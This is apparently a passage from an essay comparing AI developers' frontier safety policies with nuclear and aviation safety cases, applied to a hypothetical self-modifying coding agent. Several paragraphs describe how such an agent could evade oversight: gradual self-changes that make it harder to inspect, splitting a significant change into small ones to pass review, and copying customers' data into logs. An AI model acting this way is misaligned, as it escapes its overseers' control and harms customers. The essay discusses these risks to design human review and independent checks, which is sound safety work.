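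OpenAI has sometimes treated missing evidence as a reason for caution. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for High capability even though it had no definitive proof that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which requires someone to show that a system has crossed the threshold before the safeguards apply.

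Other parts of the framework are weaker. It treats hidden underperformance and the undermining of safeguards only as research categories, and sets no capability levels for them that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, though it says it would first assess the effect on overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change. Employees advise on and make these decisions, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees them.

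The compressed memory would probably not trigger any of this. An update comes under the framework only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. An update that raises the share of bugs a coding agent repairs from 62% to 70% would not meet that condition. The framework could therefore miss a long series of small self-modifications that each make the agent harder to inspect.

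Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed vetoes. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a capability threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic also promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

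One argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the pause may reduce total risk very little and leave the least careful developers in the lead. But the change also means that a competitor's progress can affect whether Anthropic goes ahead, even if the evidence about its own model is the same. Nothing in the nuclear guide allows an operator to accept weaker defences because another plant has done so.

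A published risk report also leaves more to judgement than a threshold does. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold could have stopped the work under a strict veto, whereas a risk report lets Anthropic explain why it thinks the overall risk is acceptable.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

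For the compressed memory, the main claim might be that a fault would cost at most 50 units a quarter. It would rest on three smaller claims: every repair passes through the outside program, the agent can't edit that program, and the program catches the faults that matter most. Each claim needs its own evidence. Listing them makes gaps easier to find. Here, nothing in the argument rules out an agent that copies customers' data into log files.

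A company that requires a complete safety case can't proceed when evidence is missing. In practice, much depends on who decides whether the case is complete. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an independent review found that its safety case was full of errors. Many of the people who worked on the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. People writing a safety case for a self-modification could easily make the same assumption about an agent with a long record of good changes.

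### How far these rules transfer to self-modification

The nuclear limits work because engineers have spent decades listing how plants fail, and have records of how often pumps and valves break. Nobody has a comparable list for coding agents. If the company set a limit of one serious fault in a million changes, it could not tell whether the compressed memory met it, and a number with so little support could do harm by making a guess look like a measurement.

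Designs also change much more slowly in the older industries. The NRC expects a risk model to match the plant as it is built and run. Operators can do this because most of the plant stays the same from year to year. If an agent changed its memory, tools and instructions every day, its risk analysis would be out of date almost immediately. The company could keep an analysis current for the parts the agent can't edit, such as the outside security program and the rollback system, and rely mainly on those parts.

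A self-modifying agent can also adapt to the rules. Plant operators may look for ways around an inconvenient limit, but the equipment they modify doesn't adapt to pass inspection. If an agent's proposals depend on which earlier ones passed, it may learn to split a significant change into insignificant ones. The railway rule about combined effects and the NRC's cumulative tracking would help, provided someone other than the agent keeps the record.

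Independence is probably the hardest feature to copy. If a company uses its own automated judge, or even a committee of its own staff, it controls the reviewer and also employs the people who want the change. A formally independent regulator also needs people who understand the system. FedScoop reports that the NRC has lost staff at an unusually high rate. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". AI companies would be even harder to review, since much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

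A company could adopt some of these rules without failure statistics or a new regulator. It could refer any self-modification that removes a method of inspection to a human reviewer, similar to how 10 CFR 50.59 treats changes to methods of evaluation. It could also refuse to count a higher repair rate as compensation for a missing layer of defence. Either rule would send the compressed memory to a human reviewer today, even though the fault probability is known only to be between 1% and 10%. The reviewer could then ask for the outside security program, a limited trial and a test with planted faults before considering the 8-unit gain.
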